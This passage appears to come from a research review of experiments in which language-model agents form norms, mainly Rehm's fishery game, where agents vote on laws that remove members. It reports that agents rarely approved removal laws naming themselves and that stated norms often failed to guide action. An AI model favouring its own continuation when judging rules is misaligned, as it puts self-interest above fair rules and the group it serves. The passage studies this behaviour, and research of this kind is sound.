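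These agents could generate, judge and revise their group's norms without a synthesiser to draft the rules or an Oracle to make the final decision. However, when voting on an amendment, they were prompted to consider whether it would improve stability and cooperation and whether anyone could exploit it, so they judged the rules by their effects on the group. They did not use the rules to judge whether their own goals, such as outlasting the other players, were legitimate.

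### Laws that decide who must leave

In Rehm's *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), agents write their laws as short programs. Five agents share a fishery for up to 12 rounds, and each needs seven units of fish per round. Whatever they leave in the lake doubles before the next round, up to the lake's capacity. An agent that runs out of fish and savings drops out permanently.

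In each round, an agent may propose a law that limits catches, imposes penalties, moves resources between members or removes a member. Software tests the law on a copy of the game and shows voters a preview of its effects. If a majority approves, the law applies automatically from then on.

Rehm tested eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 Mini and Mistral Large 3, with five runs each in three fisheries. The table gives the percentage of runs that lasted all 12 rounds without anyone starving. A run could still count if the group deliberately removed a member.

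| Lake's final capacity | Sustainable catch per round | Without laws | With laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| 65 | 32.5 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 56 | 28 | 0.0% | 2.5% |

Laws seemed to help when fish were plentiful, but the improvement was no longer statistically significant once Rehm corrected for the number of comparisons. The laws made almost no difference when fish were scarce.

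The smallest lake can feed only four agents. They would take 28 units from a full lake of 56, and the lake would refill every time. If five agents take 35 units from the full lake, the remaining 21 grow to 42. If they take 35 again, the remaining 7 grow to 14, which is enough for only two. The group therefore has to remove a member, share out savings from better times, or let someone starve.

Agents often proposed removing someone but rarely approved it. Laws whose preview named the agent to be removed made up 16.9 per cent of all proposals, but only 1.6 per cent of these laws passed, compared with 35.4 per cent of catch limits. In seven of the eight models, agents were less likely to vote for a removal law they had proposed when the preview named them than when it named someone else. Qwen 3.5 122B voted for its own law 85 per cent of the time when a peer had to leave and 3 per cent when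 it had to leave itself.

This resembles the case of the paper carrier that rewrote the depot's norm to suit itself. The agents had written general rules for choosing who must leave, but then judged the rules by whom they affected. A designer could hide the names until after the vote, but members would then approve a removal without knowing who would suffer from it.

Rehm blames the failures under scarcity mainly on the voting. Some further runs in the smallest fishery support only part of this explanation:

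| Change to the smallest fishery | Runs without starvation |
|---|---|
| One agent can enact laws without a vote | 15.0% |
| Agents reason at length before proposing and deciding | 27.5% |
| The group starts with a treasury of 100 units | 27.5% |

With the vote abolished, every removal law passed, but most groups still failed. Many of the laws may have come too late. Nobody starved in the seven runs where the first removal came by round 2, while only one of six groups that waited until round 6 or later succeeded. These numbers are small, and Rehm notes that groups able to act early may have been healthier to begin with.

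The last two changes were equally successful but led to different norms. All 11 groups that succeeded with longer reasoning removed a member, while ten of the 11 that succeeded with a treasury kept all five members by passing laws to share it. Whether the agents adopted a norm of exclusion or welfare therefore depended largely on the resources they had.

### Whether the norms come from training data

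Language models are trained on a great deal of text about norms, so agents that seem to develop a norm may only be reproducing that text. Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, raised this objection to the experiment with letters. They described the game to 14 models and asked each one ten times what the game resembled. Most recognised it as a coordination game and correctly gave the best move after a match, which was to repeat the same choice. Fewer, though still many, predicted how the game would end.

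Barrie and Törnberg concluded that an outside observer cannot tell a newly formed convention from a remembered result. They also objected that the game's code keeps the last matching word after a success, so it is trivial that agents pick it again. They argued that a convincing test would need a game that no model could have read about. They admitted that a similar problem arises with people, since economics students are more likely than others to reach the textbook outcome in such games.

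Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, answered that the difficulty lies in getting pairs that have settled on different letters to reach a common one, not in getting a single pair to agree. They asked the models whether the game was against one player or a population, and the models always answered one player. When asked for advice, the models said to keep to the first matching letter. If the agents had followed that advice, the population would never have agreed.

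Their other evidence is that conventions changed. An agent reciting the textbook answer would stay with an established letter, but committed minorities overturned established letters, and some Llama 3.1 populations abandoned one without outside pressure. The reply rebuts the claim that the models were replaying a known script, but it does not show that the agents learned to coordinate during the game. They could have started with general knowledge of coordination and adapted it to each partner.

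The objection is much stronger against the café simulation, because every language model's training data includes the norm against smoking indoors. Ren and colleagues accept that models contain many human norms, but reply that models capture the norms of particular cultures poorly and that agents representing different people will still come into conflict. Their reply is a good reason to study how agents settle on a norm, but it does not show that the no-smoking norm is new.

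Niranjani and colleagues' results show that knowing about a norm is not enough for an agent to propose it. Economists have long studied games with a shared pool and a rule that lets players pay to punish others. The agents did not propose this rule when they had to live under it, although the program that did propose it used the same model.

### Whether the prompt supplies the norms

Ren and colleagues' experiment shows that norms can spread among agents, but it is weak evidence for their claim that norms arise spontaneously, because the agents are prompted for norms. They ask the entrepreneurs for five norms in a café, give a ban on smoking indoors as the example, and describe the entrepreneurs as opposed to smoking and noise. They also prompt agents to consider whether a norm is needed when learning from conversations.

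Niranjani and colleagues use more neutral prompts. They start with a blank constitution, ask agents whether any rules need changing, and let them skip the proposal. But the program still makes agents consider the rules every ten turns, whereas a norm-autonomous agent would do so because its goals conflicted. In *Emergence World*, the first article of the constitution already lets agents revise it, and another requires them all to take part in proposals.

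The experiment with letters avoids this problem because its prompt mentions neither norms nor a population. But it rewards matching choices, and it produced only a convention. None of these experiments shows agents inventing both a norm and the practice of making norms. A useful test would put agents in conflict, let them talk freely, and see whether they start making demands of one another without being asked for rules.

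Prompts can also affect how agents judge a norm. In a separate experiment, Rehm kept a removal law and the state of the fishery fixed and added a short note to the voters' instructions. Depending on the note, voters' agreement to their own removal ranged from 2.5 to 91 per cent. Notes about the community raised agreement most. A note saying that removal required due process lowered it more than one saying that the removed agent would die.

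An agent whose verdict depends this much on one sentence has no stable standard for judging norms. People's judgements also change with wording, and some of Rehm's notes gave voters relevant information, such as whether the removed agent would survive. But a designer who wrote the instructions could largely decide the vote in advance while the agents appeared to govern themselves.

### Whether a stated norm guides action

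An agent may state a norm and then ignore it. The players in the letter game said it was best to stay with the first letter that matched, but they switched letters when they met partners who chose differently. Their statements were about a game with one partner, so the mismatch is partly due to a misunderstanding of the situation. Even so, asking an agent about its strategy is a poor way to predict what it will do.

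Ren and colleagues measured which norms their agents had accepted and how the agents acted, and found that the norms and actions came to match. However, the program lists each agent's norms in its planning prompt, with an instruction to make plans that fit them. The result shows that the models can follow such an instruction, but not that an agent would remember a norm without the reminder or keep to it when an important goal was at stake.

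The fixed constitutions provide better evidence that written norms can change behaviour. On the grid, where agents could attack and steal, one rule prohibited both unless someone had attacked them that turn. Conflict fell to zero in groups with this rule, compared with 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1 in groups that wrote their own rules. In the game with the shared pool, agents followed the rule to contribute everything even when the pool shrank their money. They had no procedure for amending that rule, but they could still have broken it.

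Software carries out Rehm's laws, which avoids the gap between words and actions. Because the laws are hard constraints once passed, the experiment cannot show whether the agents would have followed them willingly. It does show how well agents understood what they were voting for. Rehm took a law from an earlier run and changed only when its removal clause took effect. When the preview named the agent who would be removed immediately, 8 per cent of votes were in favour. When the removal would happen in a later round, so that the preview showed no effects, 55 per cent were in favour. Showing voters the full code did not eliminate this difference, even though most of them described the removal in their own words before they voted.
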